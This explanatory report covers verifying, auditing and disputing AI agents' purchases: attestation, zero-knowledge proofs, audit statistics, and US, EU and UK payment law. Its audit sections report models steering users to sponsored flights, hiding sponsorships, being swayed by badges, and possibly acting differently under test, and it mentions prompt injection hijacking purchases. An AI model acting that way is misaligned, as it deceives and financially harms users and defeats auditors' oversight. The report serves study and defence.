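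The protected mode slows the model modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small model, Llama-3-8B, on one Nvidia chip with and without this mode. With a single request at a time, it cut output by about 15% and added 6 milliseconds to the wait for the first token. With 64 requests at once, it cut output by about 3% and added 11 milliseconds to the wait.

With Apple's design, the woman with the benefits file could be sure that listed software handled her request, but the system deliberately keeps no record she could later use to prove what happened. An agent's operator could have the attested software sign hashes of its input and output, then give her the signed hashes. Even then, the attestation would cover only software inside the protected machine, but an agent often acts through a browser or another company's tools.

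### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker need not trust a manufacturer. The operator publishes a commitment to its model, a short value that fixes the model's numbers without revealing them. With each answer, the operator supplies a proof that the committed model produced that output from the given input. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the model or repeating the computation.

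Producing these proofs takes far longer than producing the answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured the 2024 system zkLLM on a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters. *DiFR* (2025) collects results for zkLLM on a larger model and for a more general method. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is meant for proving how a company trained a model, but it includes proofs of the model's calculations on a 512-token text.

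| System | Model size | Time to produce the proof | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one inference | *Towards Verifiable AI* |
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 803 seconds for one pass through the model | *DiFR* |
| General-purpose compiler | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds per token | *DiFR* |
| zkLLMPoT | 0.125 billion | 15.7 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens | *zkLLMPoT* |

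A language model writes one token per pass. At 803 seconds a pass, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days. On one chip rented at an assumed $3 an hour, that would cost about $1,300. zkLLMPoT's times are much shorter, partly because it handles a finished text at once instead of proving each token as the model writes it. Its times also count only the parts of the calculation that the proof covers. All these models are small by current standards. Llama-3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, has about 30 times as many parameters as the largest of them.

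*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer, a stage in the model's calculation, so that many machines can work on it at once. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total work. Checking a proof is much easier than making one. In the test on the 7-billion-parameter model, the proof was 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check.

The lighter protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* uses spot checks. The operator commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation with a Merkle root, then reveals the values along one path through the model. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, and verifying the revealed values took 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes, and the assurance is weaker because one path covers only part of the calculation.

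Even a full proof of inference covers only the model's calculation. It can show that the model produced an instruction to submit a form listing two adults, but not that the agent's other software submitted that form unchanged. It also cannot show that the input was what the user typed, unless she signed it or kept a hash of it.

### Keeping records without exposing people

The records that would settle a dispute can reveal a lot about people. A full log of the benefits task would contain the woman's email, her household details and a message from her brother, who never agreed to any of it. Apple, by contrast, left general-purpose logging out of its servers.

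*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the content of each event and can reveal one event without the others, which is called selective disclosure. The woman could show the agency the entry for the household field, with proof that it belongs to the log, and keep the rest of her inbox private. Hashing alone would not hide a one-digit answer, so the software has to add random data to the answer before hashing it and reveal that data only with the entry.

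The person who chooses what to reveal can mislead by leaving things out. An operator might disclose the entry in which the agent displayed a confirmation but not the one in which the user objected. Numbered entries, as in *aiAuthZ*, help because a reader who receives entries 4 and 6 can ask for entry 5. In the chat system by Xing and colleagues, when a user shares an excerpt, both the user and the server sign it. The recipient can tell that nobody has altered the excerpt, but it may still leave out context.

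Deletion raises a similar conflict. *aiAuthZ* erases the content of entries after a retention period but keeps their hashes and the decisions they record, so the hash chain can still be verified. Xing and colleagues replace a deleted conversation with a marker that preserves evidence of the conversation's earlier state. A record that the user wrote something therefore remains after she deletes the text.

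Suppose an operator erases content after 90 days, and the woman learns of the extra adult five months later when her payment drops. The log would still show that an entry existed, but not which email the agent read. If she had received a copy at the time, she could show that it matches the remaining hash. An operator should keep records for at least as long as people can dispute an action, or give users their own copies before erasing anything.

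The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Zhao notes that this duty applies from December 2027 for a group of uses that includes recruitment, and from August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The article imposing this duty does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A screener could comply by logging every score and still not keep the CV text as the software read it, which would have shown that the software misread the applicant's dates.

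### An accurate record of an unwanted action

Suppose the operator in the benefits case could prove that the right model ran, that it received the user's instruction and the email, that it produced the form with two adults, and that nobody has changed the record since. The form would still be false. The proof would help the user by showing a caseworker that the number came from the agent's reading of an email and not from her, but only if someone compared the agent's action with what she had asked for.

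That comparison is easy when the instruction was "do not buy", but much harder when a user asks for "something nice for my nephew" and receives a drum kit. The record can show exactly how the agent chose the drum kit, but not what the user meant, which was never part of the computation. According to Zhao, even if every record survives, it is impossible to establish what a person understood when approving an action. In the email example, the missing approval shows that the firm broke its policy, but not that the employee didn't want to send the email.

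A mandate or receipt helps by recording what the user authorised, though she may have authorised something she did not want. Proof of execution can show that an agent ran the published model on the right input, but not that the agent is loyal to the user. If the agent always prefers its operator's partner shops, only tests across many purchases would reveal the preference.

### Comparing the methods

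For a $28 shirt, a signed log and a card statement are probably enough, since a zero-knowledge proof could cost far more than the shirt. Attestation makes more sense for an operator that handles medical or benefits records for many people, because the operator can spread the cost over all of them.

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | Delay | What one still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident log with its root held outside | The record has not changed since the outsider received the root | 0.9% more storage in one prototype | Milliseconds | The operator recorded events fully and truthfully |
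| The same log with witnesses | Everyone sees the same record | Small for the operator, plus the witnesses' work | Until someone compares roots | Enough witnesses are honest |
| Comparison with a bank's or agency's records | The action took place, and the log omits none that those records contain | Access to both sets of records and someone's time | After the event | The bank or agency kept complete records |
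| Statistical test | A different model is probably answering | Many test questions and a reference model or service | Until enough answers arrive | The reference is genuine, and the supplier does not recognise the test |
| Hardware attestation | Which software ran, and its input and output if it signs them | 3% to 15% less output in one test | 6 to 11 milliseconds before the first token | The manufacturer and whoever certifies the hardware |
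| Zero-knowledge proof | This model produced this output from this input | About $1,300 for 2,000 tokens, on the assumptions above | More than 18 days for the same answer | The mathematics, the proof software and the published commitment to the model |

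## Auditing whether the system serves its user

Suppose an agent chooses between two similar shirts and buys the one from a shop that pays its operator a commission. The mandate is valid, the log is complete, and the agent may have had a good reason, such as faster delivery. If it picks that shop in 55 of every 100 such choices, and would have picked it in 50 without the commission, then the commission caused five of those purchases, but nobody can tell which five. An auditor can find this bias only by giving the agent many similar tasks and measuring how often it picks that shop. Carelessness also has to be measured as a rate, because any agent will sometimes miss a cheaper shirt.

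Operators have commercial reasons to steer users. OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026, and *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) explains that users could avoid the ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages. Selling ads gives outsiders a reason to check whether a company lets advertisers influence its system's answers, though it does not show that the company does so.

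### The steps of an audit

For the shirt-buying agent, an audit could go as follows:

1. Define the user's interest. Nobody can score "a good shirt", but an auditor can score "the cheapest cotton shirt in medium that arrives by Friday".
2. Build matched tasks. Each task has two versions with the same request, shirts and prices.
3. Vary one factor. In one version, for example, the agent's instructions mention that a certain shop pays commission.
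4. Repeat. The agent may answer the same request differently each time, so the auditor runs both versions many times and with many products.
5. Compare the results with a benchmark, such as the best shirt available. An agent that buys the wrong shirt equally often in both versions is not responding to the commission, but it is still serving its user badly.
6. Retest after every model update, because the new model may choose differently.

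The first step involves the most judgement. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and gave agents requests that each had exactly one best answer. A request might be for a laptop under $1,000 that is both the lightest and the longest-running. Because one laptop wins on both counts, the researchers never have to decide how much extra weight an hour of battery life is worth, but real requests usually involve such trade-offs.

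Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, put a dollar value on each order instead. In their simulated market, customers' agents order from restaurants' agents, and each purchase gets a score:

customer's gain = value of the order × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the restaurant offers every dish and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 otherwise. The value is twice the average price of the dishes, so an order whose dishes average $20 is worth $40. Paying $18 at a restaurant with the requested parking gains the customer $22, and paying $15 at one without parking loses her $15. Treating a meal without parking as worthless is harsh, but the rule lets the researchers add up results across many customers.

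*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) takes a third approach. It mostly measures what influences an agent's choice, on the view that shopping often has no single right product. This can reveal a bias without agreement on what the user should have bought, but it does not measure how much worse off the bias leaves her.

### How many trials an audit needs

Chance alone will produce some difference between the two versions of a task, so the auditor needs enough trials to tell a real shift from luck. By convention, the test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real shift 80% of the time. If the agent picks the partner shop at rate p₁ in one version and p₂ in the other, then roughly:

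trials of each version = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For a shift from 50% to 55%:

7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2475) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

The audit therefore needs about 1,560 trials of each version, or 3,120 in all. Detecting a small shift takes many more trials than detecting a large one.

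| Shift in how often the agent picks the partner shop | Trials of each version |
|---|---|
| 50% to 70% | about 90 |
| 50% to 60% | about 380 |
| 50% to 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% to 51% | about 39,200 |

A single user could not realistically detect the five-point shift. Suppose she makes 40 such purchases a year. She would expect 20 from the partner shop without steering and 22 with it, but chance alone typically moves the yearly count by about three in either direction. Even if she knew that the rate without steering was exactly 50%, she would need about 780 purchases to detect the shift reliably, which would take her nearly 20 years. In practice she does not know that rate, because she never sees what the agent would have bought without the commission. Across a million such purchases by all the agent's users, the same shift would bring the partner shop 50,000 extra sales.

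An auditor can often reduce the number of trials by comparing the two versions task by task. Suppose the agent picks the same shop in both versions of 90% of tasks. In 7.5% it picks the partner only when there is a commission, and in 2.5% only when there is none, which again makes a five-point shift. If the commission had no effect, the disagreements would split about evenly, so about 310 pairs, or 620 trials, would be enough to detect this three-to-one split. But pairing helps only if the agent is fairly consistent. If its choice between the two shops is close to a coin toss each time, the auditor needs about 1,560 pairs and gains nothing from pairing.

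Running one task 1,560 times would reveal a lot about that task but little about shopping in general. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests a simulated shopping agent in six product categories, all built from the same template of two products and three features. It therefore warns against reading its narrow margin of error as evidence about real shops. Li and colleagues calculate their margins of error by task instead of treating every run as independent.

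### Position, badges and the first offer

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a mock shopping site. Each model made between about 3,750 and 3,950 choices while the researchers randomly changed where products appeared and which badges they carried. From the choices they estimated a number, b, for each feature's influence. If an agent chooses a product with probability p, adding the feature changes the probability to:

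p × eᵇ / (1 − p + p × eᵇ)

For Claude Sonnet 4 and the badge "Overall Pick", b is 1.06 and eᵇ is about 2.89. If the agent would choose a product 10% of the time without the badge, it would choose it 0.289 / (0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%, of the time with it.

| Change to a product chosen 10% of the time | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
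| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The badges were assigned at random, so they carried no information about quality, yet with Gemini 2.5 Flash a seller who had "Overall Pick" could charge 138% more without losing sales. Moving from the second row to the first let a seller roughly double the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but raise it by only 17% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the agents to ignore position did little to reduce this effect. People also favour products near the top of a page, and the study had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether users would have chosen better themselves.

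In Magentic Marketplace, agents often chose badly even though no seller was paying for influence. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers gave an agent the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When agents had to search for themselves, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 cut customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

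One likely reason is that the agents tended to accept the first offer. Depending on the model and the market, they did so between 60% and 100% of the time, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. A customer whose dinner arrives as ordered can't tell that her agent never considered the second offer. Bansal and colleagues think the harm from extra choice may partly reflect how they designed the market, so the percentages may not carry over to real markets.

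### When the marketplace wants a different sale

Li and colleagues tested how AI agents shop when a marketplace favours certain products. They ran every task in a neutral version and in one that used eight common sales techniques, including sponsored placement, biased ranking, urgency messages, and fees shown only late in the purchase. Both versions had the same request, products and prices, and neither version contained false information about them. Across 52 tasks and five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of neutral runs and 17.3% of runs with the sales techniques.

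On the general shopping site, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, always bought the best product when no techniques were in use. When the techniques were tested one at a time, it did so 63.3% of the time with sponsored placement, 75% with biased ranking, and 83.3% with late fees. Each of the other five techniques lowered the rate by 1.7 to 10 percentage points.

This is compatible with *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, which found that a "sponsored" label made agents slightly less likely to choose a product. That study held the product's position fixed, whereas a seller who pays for sponsorship usually gets a better position as well. In another test by Li and colleagues, agents never bought one inferior product in its normal place, although they looked at it in 45 of 60 runs. When the researchers moved it to a sponsored slot near the top, the agents bought it in 48 of 60. Auditors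 who tested only the label could wrongly conclude that advertising does not work on agents.

Newer models resist the sales techniques better. On the shopping site with all eight techniques and little reasoning, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never bought the best product, while GPT-5.5 did so in 11.7% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7%. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90%. That site had only about 70 products per task. When Li and colleagues enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol at the same high reasoning setting bought the best product in 90% of neutral runs but in none of the 50 runs with the sales techniques. In all 50, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

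Because the main comparison uses all eight techniques at once, the researchers describe it as a stress test rather than an estimate of how often agents fail on real sites. It did suggest a fix, which was to give the agent a fixed written list of what the user wanted and a tool for checking, before it paid, whether it had searched widely enough. With this fix, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in the large catalogue in 80% of runs, compared with only 13.3% when it was given similar advice in its instructions. The fix also slowed the agent, with a cheaper model taking 2.6 times as long in the smaller catalogue.

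### When the operator has a sponsor

A user's own agent may not protect her from a shop's sales techniques, because the agent's operator can have sponsors too. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as flight-booking assistants. The system prompt, instructions that the operator writes and the user normally does not see, suggested favouring certain airlines that paid commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or a similar one at little more than half the price.

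Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well-off (64.1%) than to those who seemed poorer (48.6%). An audit with only one kind of test customer would miss that difference. Audits should also measure more than one behaviour. Claude 4.5 Opus seldom recommended the sponsored flight, but in a separate test it failed to disclose a sponsorship 98% of the time.

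View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a travel blogger's response, objects that the models were only following instructions and that the cheapest flight is not always the best one. The first objection is only partly right. Wu and colleagues worded the sponsorship as a suggestion, and models given the same suggestion behaved very differently from one another, so obeying it was not automatic. The second is fair, since a wealthy traveller may happily pay more for an airline she prefers. The study shows what many models would do if a company asked, but the blogger is correct that it does not show any company steering its customers.

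*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten models that anyone can download and two older ones from OpenAI. The ten downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, that average fell to 1.0%, and the rate for the two OpenAI models fell from 53% to zero. Asking for a table is an easy defence for someone who wants advice. It is less useful to someone who has told an agent to go ahead and buy, because she may never see the table.

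An agent can also steer a user by leaving out a question. If it never asks whether battery life matters to her, it can recommend a sponsored laptop without saying anything false. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* simulated this and found no effect when the agent had only a mild incentive to favour a sponsor. The harm appeared when the researchers explicitly told the agent not to ask about the rival product's main strength. To catch this, an audit must start with a vague request and let the agent choose its questions, because a complete list of requirements would already answer any question the agent might leave out.

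### What different testers can see

Li and colleagues could switch off the sales techniques because they had built the marketplaces. Someone testing a real agent from outside cannot switch off a sponsorship, so she lacks the neutral version that makes the comparison convincing. She can still vary her own request, or compare the agent's purchases with offers she has gathered by hand. If a sponsorship starts on a known date, she can compare purchases before and after that date, although prices and the model may also have changed.

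| Who runs the test | Main advantage | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | It can switch a sponsorship on and off and study real purchases | Problems it has no wish to look for or publish |
| An outsider using the public product | She needs no permission and sees what customers see | Hidden instructions, the neutral version, and changes to the model during the test |
| An independent auditor with internal access | It can run both versions and read the agent's instructions | Records the operator withholds, and changes after the audit ends |

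Most published experiments fit none of these rows exactly. Wu and colleagues and Maier and colleagues wrote their own system prompts, so they learned how the models respond to a sponsor but not what instructions any company gives its agent. Researchers can also lose access to the models. Maier and colleagues could still access only two of the four OpenAI models in the original study. One of those, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of their trials, compared with about 71% implied by the original results. They think OpenAI had most likely changed the model behind the name, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

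Internal access solves several of these problems, and the best audit would probably combine it with unannounced purchases through the public product. Using both tests could reveal that an agent looks fair in the operator's test system but favours partner shops when ordinary accounts use it, a difference that neither test would reveal alone.

### Whether the agent behaves differently under test

An operator that recognises an auditor's account could switch off steering for that account, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions when their software detected a test. The model might also behave differently during an audit without anyone intending it. A simulated shop with invented brands and no other customers does not look much like a real one, and a model that treats the task as an exercise may search more carefully than it would for a customer.

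Auditors can make their tests harder to detect by using ordinary accounts, realistic requests and varied timing, and by completing some real purchases. They can also compare test results with the operator's records of real sales. If the agent picks partner shops in 50% of tests and 58% of comparable real purchases, the operator should explain the difference. The reason may be innocent, since real customers may prefer those shops. To check, the auditor can build new tasks from the real requests and see whether the difference remains.

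### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that the operator chooses and pays has a reason to avoid reporting bad news, because the operator can hire someone else next year. The operator can also narrow the audit's scope. An auditor asked only whether the agent obeys spending limits could report honestly without mentioning commissions. A regulator could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that all operators contribute to. Consumer organisations could also pay for tests that use the public product, but they would get internal access only if the law or a contract required it. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* calls on policymakers to require meaningful auditing of agents, alongside a legal duty to act for the user.

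Research has conflicts of interest too. Microsoft, which sells AI agents, employs most of the researchers behind *Magentic Marketplace* and *CAVEAT*. Their results are unflattering to agents, and Bansal and colleagues published their code so that others can check it. An outsider without that code has to trust the researchers' judgement on many small choices.

### What auditors should publish

Maier and colleagues saw how much those small choices matter when they first rebuilt the flight experiment from its written description. Three hidden faults each moved a result by tens of percentage points. In one, the grading program ran out of space before giving a verdict, so the sponsored flight appeared to win only 4.7% of the time, when the original results implied about 65%. In another, the grading program counted the word "sponsoring" in the model's private reasoning as telling the user about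 the sponsorship, so the measured rate of concealment was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

Either mistake could have cleared an agent that was steering its users. A published audit should therefore include the exact instructions, the model version and date, the number of trials, the grading program, and the agent's answers with any personal details removed. It should also identify who paid for the audit and list any tests the operator refused to allow.

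*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes public dashboards that would show how strongly each agent responds to price, ratings, position and badges. Users could then avoid an agent that strongly favors products with badges. Developers would have to update the figures whenever they changed the model, since the study found that model updates can drastically shift sales among products. But auditors should release each set of test tasks only after replacing it, because an operator could train its agent to pass tasks published in advance.

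## Disputing a payment an AI agent made

An audit may lead an operator to fix its agent, but a user who has already paid for the wrong thing has to complain to the shop, her bank or the operator to get her money back. Her chances depend on what went wrong and how she paid. According to Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from a company that handles card disputes for merchants, no law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom is written for purchases by AI agents. Banks and courts have to apply rules meant for people who buy things themselves or lend someone a card.

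### Four complaints

A user who says "I didn't authorise this" can mean several things. Someone may have stolen her card details or taken over her agent's account. Her agent may have exceeded its instructions, for example by spending $1,200 when her limit was $800. It may have followed every instruction and still chosen badly. Or the agent may have ordered properly and the shop sent the wrong goods, or none.

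| Complaint | What someone has to prove | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger used the agent or the card | Who started the purchase | The operator and the bank, in login, device and card records |
| The agent exceeded its instructions | What the user allowed, and that the purchase went beyond it | The operator; also the shop and the wallet if they received a mandate |
| The agent obeyed but chose badly | That the user's request implied a condition the agent ignored | The operator, in its record of the options; the shop, in its terms |
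| The goods were wrong or never came | What the shop promised and what arrived | The shop, the delivery company and the user |

A payment is hardest to dispute when the agent followed the user's instructions but chose badly. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a flight matching all the user's criteria but leaves her only an hour to clear customs and recheck her bags during the connection. She could argue that her request implied a usable ticket, but the airline could reply that it sold exactly the ticket the agent ordered.

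The categories also overlap. If a criminal plants text on a web page that leads a user's agent to buy something, a stranger caused the purchase, but the agent made it with access the user had given it. An October 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, warns that a misreading, a hijacked agent and an impostor may be hard to tell apart early in a dispute, though each could lead to a very different outcome.

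The law firm FBT Gibbons uses the word "misauthorized" for purchases in which the user delegated something and every system worked, but the result was not what she expected. Its article on these losses, also on Mondaq, describes what each party would argue. The user would say she never approved this price. The shop would say it received a valid order through an approved channel, and the payment company would say it saw a valid card. The operator would say its settings permitted the purchase. As in the shirt case, every account may be true but incomplete.

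### One sofa and three ways to pay

Suppose a user in the United States tells an agent to buy a sofa for no more than $800, and it buys one for $1,200. The shop delivers the sofa as advertised. She should first ask the shop to take it back, because a return requires no proof of what she told the agent. If the agent accepted a final sale, she has to rely on the rules for her method of payment.

Debit cards fall under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The regulation treats a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit. If a thief had bought the sofa, the user would lose at most $50 by reporting it within two business days and at most $500 by reporting it later, according to Chargeflow. If she doesn't report the transfer within 60 days of the bank statement, nothing limits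 her losses from later transfers.

But the agent used access she had given it. Goodwin explains that the law presumes a transfer is authorised when a consumer gives an agent her credentials to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what she intended. She would then bear the whole $1,200, including the $400 above her limit. The delivered sofa may also count as a benefit, which would give the bank a second reason to refuse.

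Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act, limits her liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, or to the amount taken before she notified the card issuer if that is less. However, a purchase counts as authorised if the buyer had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority exists when someone's conduct gives others good reason to believe that an agent may act for them. The shop saw a valid card and didn't know about the $800 limit, so the agent could well have had apparent authority to buy the sofa.

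If she paid by credit card, she can also dispute a charge for goods that she did not accept or that the shop did not deliver as agreed. She must send the issuer notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer then has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to resolve the dispute. If she refuses the sofa at delivery, she can argue that she never accepted it. If she keeps it, her case is weak because the shop delivered what the agent ordered. She would have a much better claim if the sofa arrived late or damaged, whether she or the agent placed the order.

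Bank wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. A bank and its customer may agree in advance on a commercially reasonable security procedure, such as a code sent to her phone. If the bank follows the procedure in good faith, the payment generally binds her even when nobody authorised it. An agent or a thief that can complete the procedure can therefore commit her to the full amount.

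| | Debit card | Credit card | Bank wire |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the payment counts as hers | She gave the agent access | The agent had actual, implied or apparent authority | The bank followed the agreed procedure in good faith |
| Her loss if a thief bought the sofa and she reported it at once | At most $50 | At most $50 | Generally $1,200 if the bank followed the procedure |
| Her likely loss if her agent overspent | $1,200 | $1,200, unless she can show that she did not accept the sofa | $1,200 |

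With either card, the user has better protection against a thief than against her own agent's mistake.

Paying in stablecoins gives her even less protection. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* notes that x402, the protocol through which agents pay for web services, gives nobody a right to reverse a payment. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze or reverse transfers in cases of fraud, but they usually do so only when a court or the police request it. The agent's choice of payment method may therefore determine whether she can dispute the purchase, so she should choose the method herself.

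### Whether the law on lent cards covers software

The rule that makes the user pay for her agent's overspending comes from cases where one person lends another a card. Under the official interpretation of Regulation E by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation, a consumer who gives her card or code to someone such as a relative or co-worker is fully liable if that person spends more than she allowed. She remains liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. On this reading, a user would have to notify the bank as well as tell her agent to stop.

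Lawyers disagree about whether this applies to AI agents. Goodwin considers the question between user and bank largely settled, and says the user is responsible whether she gave her credentials to a human or an AI. FBT Gibbons is more cautious. It says that if an agent buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, current interpretation "suggests" the purchase may not count as unauthorised. The firm sees a gap in Regulation E, because its only test is whether the consumer authorised the transfer, and it has no category for an agent that exceeded its permission.

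According to Chargeflow, the law firm Fenwick and the Consumer Bankers Association have both asked whether an AI agent is a "person" to whom the consumer gave access. If it is not, the rule about lent cards might not apply, though this may help consumers less than it seems. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one started by a person other than the consumer, so a bank could reply that the agent was a tool she used and no other person was involved. If a court treated the agent's operator as the person instead, the bank could say that she had given the operator her credentials, so the rule about lent cards would apply.

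The CFPB could settle the matter. In March 2026 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, asked it to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. By November, Chargeflow had found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents.

A user who loses against her bank may still have a claim against the operator. Goodwin regards these disputes as the real source of legal risk because payment law does not resolve them. Courts would have to apply general principles of contract and agency case by case, considering what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The sofa dispute would be fairly easy to decide if the operator's records contained the $800 limit. The flight dispute would be harder, since the user said nothing about connections and nobody can list every condition in advance.

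### What the card networks require

Card networks have their own rules for a chargeback, in which a bank reverses a card payment after a dispute. Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti (2026), in *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions*, date Visa's framework for agent payments to 18 April 2026. Chargeflow describes the edition of 24 October, which sets these requirements for companies that provide paying agents:

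- The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent and verify her identity before it stores her card or acts on payment instructions.
- Each instruction must have an expiry date, and the agent may use only criteria that the cardholder has set.
- The provider must keep an order confirmation available for at least 120 days after the payment is processed.
- If the cardholder agrees to repeated purchases, her consent lasts until she changes it, cancels it or lets it expire.

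The same section makes the cardholder responsible for any action the provider takes. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the technology company TinyFish, quotes an earlier edition, under which she is responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". If an agent buys a $1,200 sofa on an $800 limit, it breaks Visa's rule on criteria, but the cardholder is still responsible for the purchase. Visa can disqualify the provider, but that does not refund her. The breach might help her in a claim against the provider, and Goodwin notes that even following the network's rules does not protect a provider from such claims.

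Visa's rules govern the financial institutions in its network, so they do not remove a cardholder's rights under federal law. They also add no procedure for disputes about agents. TinyFish found no reason code (a category under which a bank can file a chargeback) for agents in Visa's or Mastercard's public guides. A cardholder who denies making an online purchase still uses the existing category, as TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This* points out. That category fits purchases made with a stolen card much better than purchases that went wrong because of a bad connection.

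The 120 days may also be too short. A credit card statement can arrive a month after a purchase, the user then has 60 days to complain, and the issuer has up to 90 days to respond:

30 + 60 + 90 = 180 days

A provider that deleted the confirmation after 120 days would comply with Visa's rule, even though the dispute could continue for another 60 days. A confirmation also shows only what the agent ordered. The reported requirements do not oblige the provider to keep the agent's reasons for choosing one flight over another.

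By the middle of 2026, Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents, according to FBT Gibbons, so anyone handling a dispute had to work from the older categories. These separate payments the cardholder starts herself from payments a merchant starts later with permission she gave earlier, such as a monthly subscription. If an agent buys a sofa while its user is at work, the payment fits neither category, because she is not there to confirm it and may never have dealt with the shop before.

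Mastercard has instead set conditions for agent payments through separate programmes. Chargeflow reports that Mastercard asks for clear user intent, secure credentials and an agent that others can verify, but that its guidance does not mention liability or disputes. Mastercard and Google also developed Verifiable Intent, a tamper-resistant record of what the user wanted and what the agent did. Such a record could show that an agent broke an $800 limit, but Mastercard would still need a rule about who pays in that case.

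American Express went further in April 2026, announcing that it would in future protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error. The agent must be registered with American Express and must send the company the customer's authenticated purchase intent. The announcement says that terms and conditions will apply, but it does not define "error" or say which customers are eligible. An overpriced sofa would probably qualify if the agent had sent the $800 limit. It is less clear whether a legal but useless flight connection would. A customer could also lose protection if the operator failed to have the agent send her intent, and she might never see that omission.

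American Express is better placed than most to make such a promise because it issues the card, runs the network and deals with the merchant. It can compare the customer's intent with the cart without asking three companies for their records.

Some products avoid part of the problem by having the user approve each payment. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and Chargeflow says users confirm every purchase with a biometric check such as Face ID. A user who confirmed a $1,200 fare on her own phone would struggle to argue that the agent overspent. But if the screen showed only the airline and the fare, she could still approve the flight without noticing that it had a one-hour connection. OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance, which would bring back disputes about what they allowed.

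### The United Kingdom and the European Union

UK law treats a payment as authorised if the payer consented in the way that she and her payment provider agreed. Someone else may start the payment for her, so an agent can make a valid payment. Chargeflow says the open question is whether a particular purchase fell within her consent. If the $1,200 sofa fell outside it, the payment provider would usually bear the loss unless she had acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. This might leave a British user better off than an American with a debit card, but a bank could argue that by connecting the agent to her account, she consented to whatever it bought.

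HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation consultation* says that the current regulations predate the development of AI and may not fully accommodate AI agents. It asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. The government had described such legal questions as a priority in July, according to Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026). The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026). The Treasury had published no response by 16 November.

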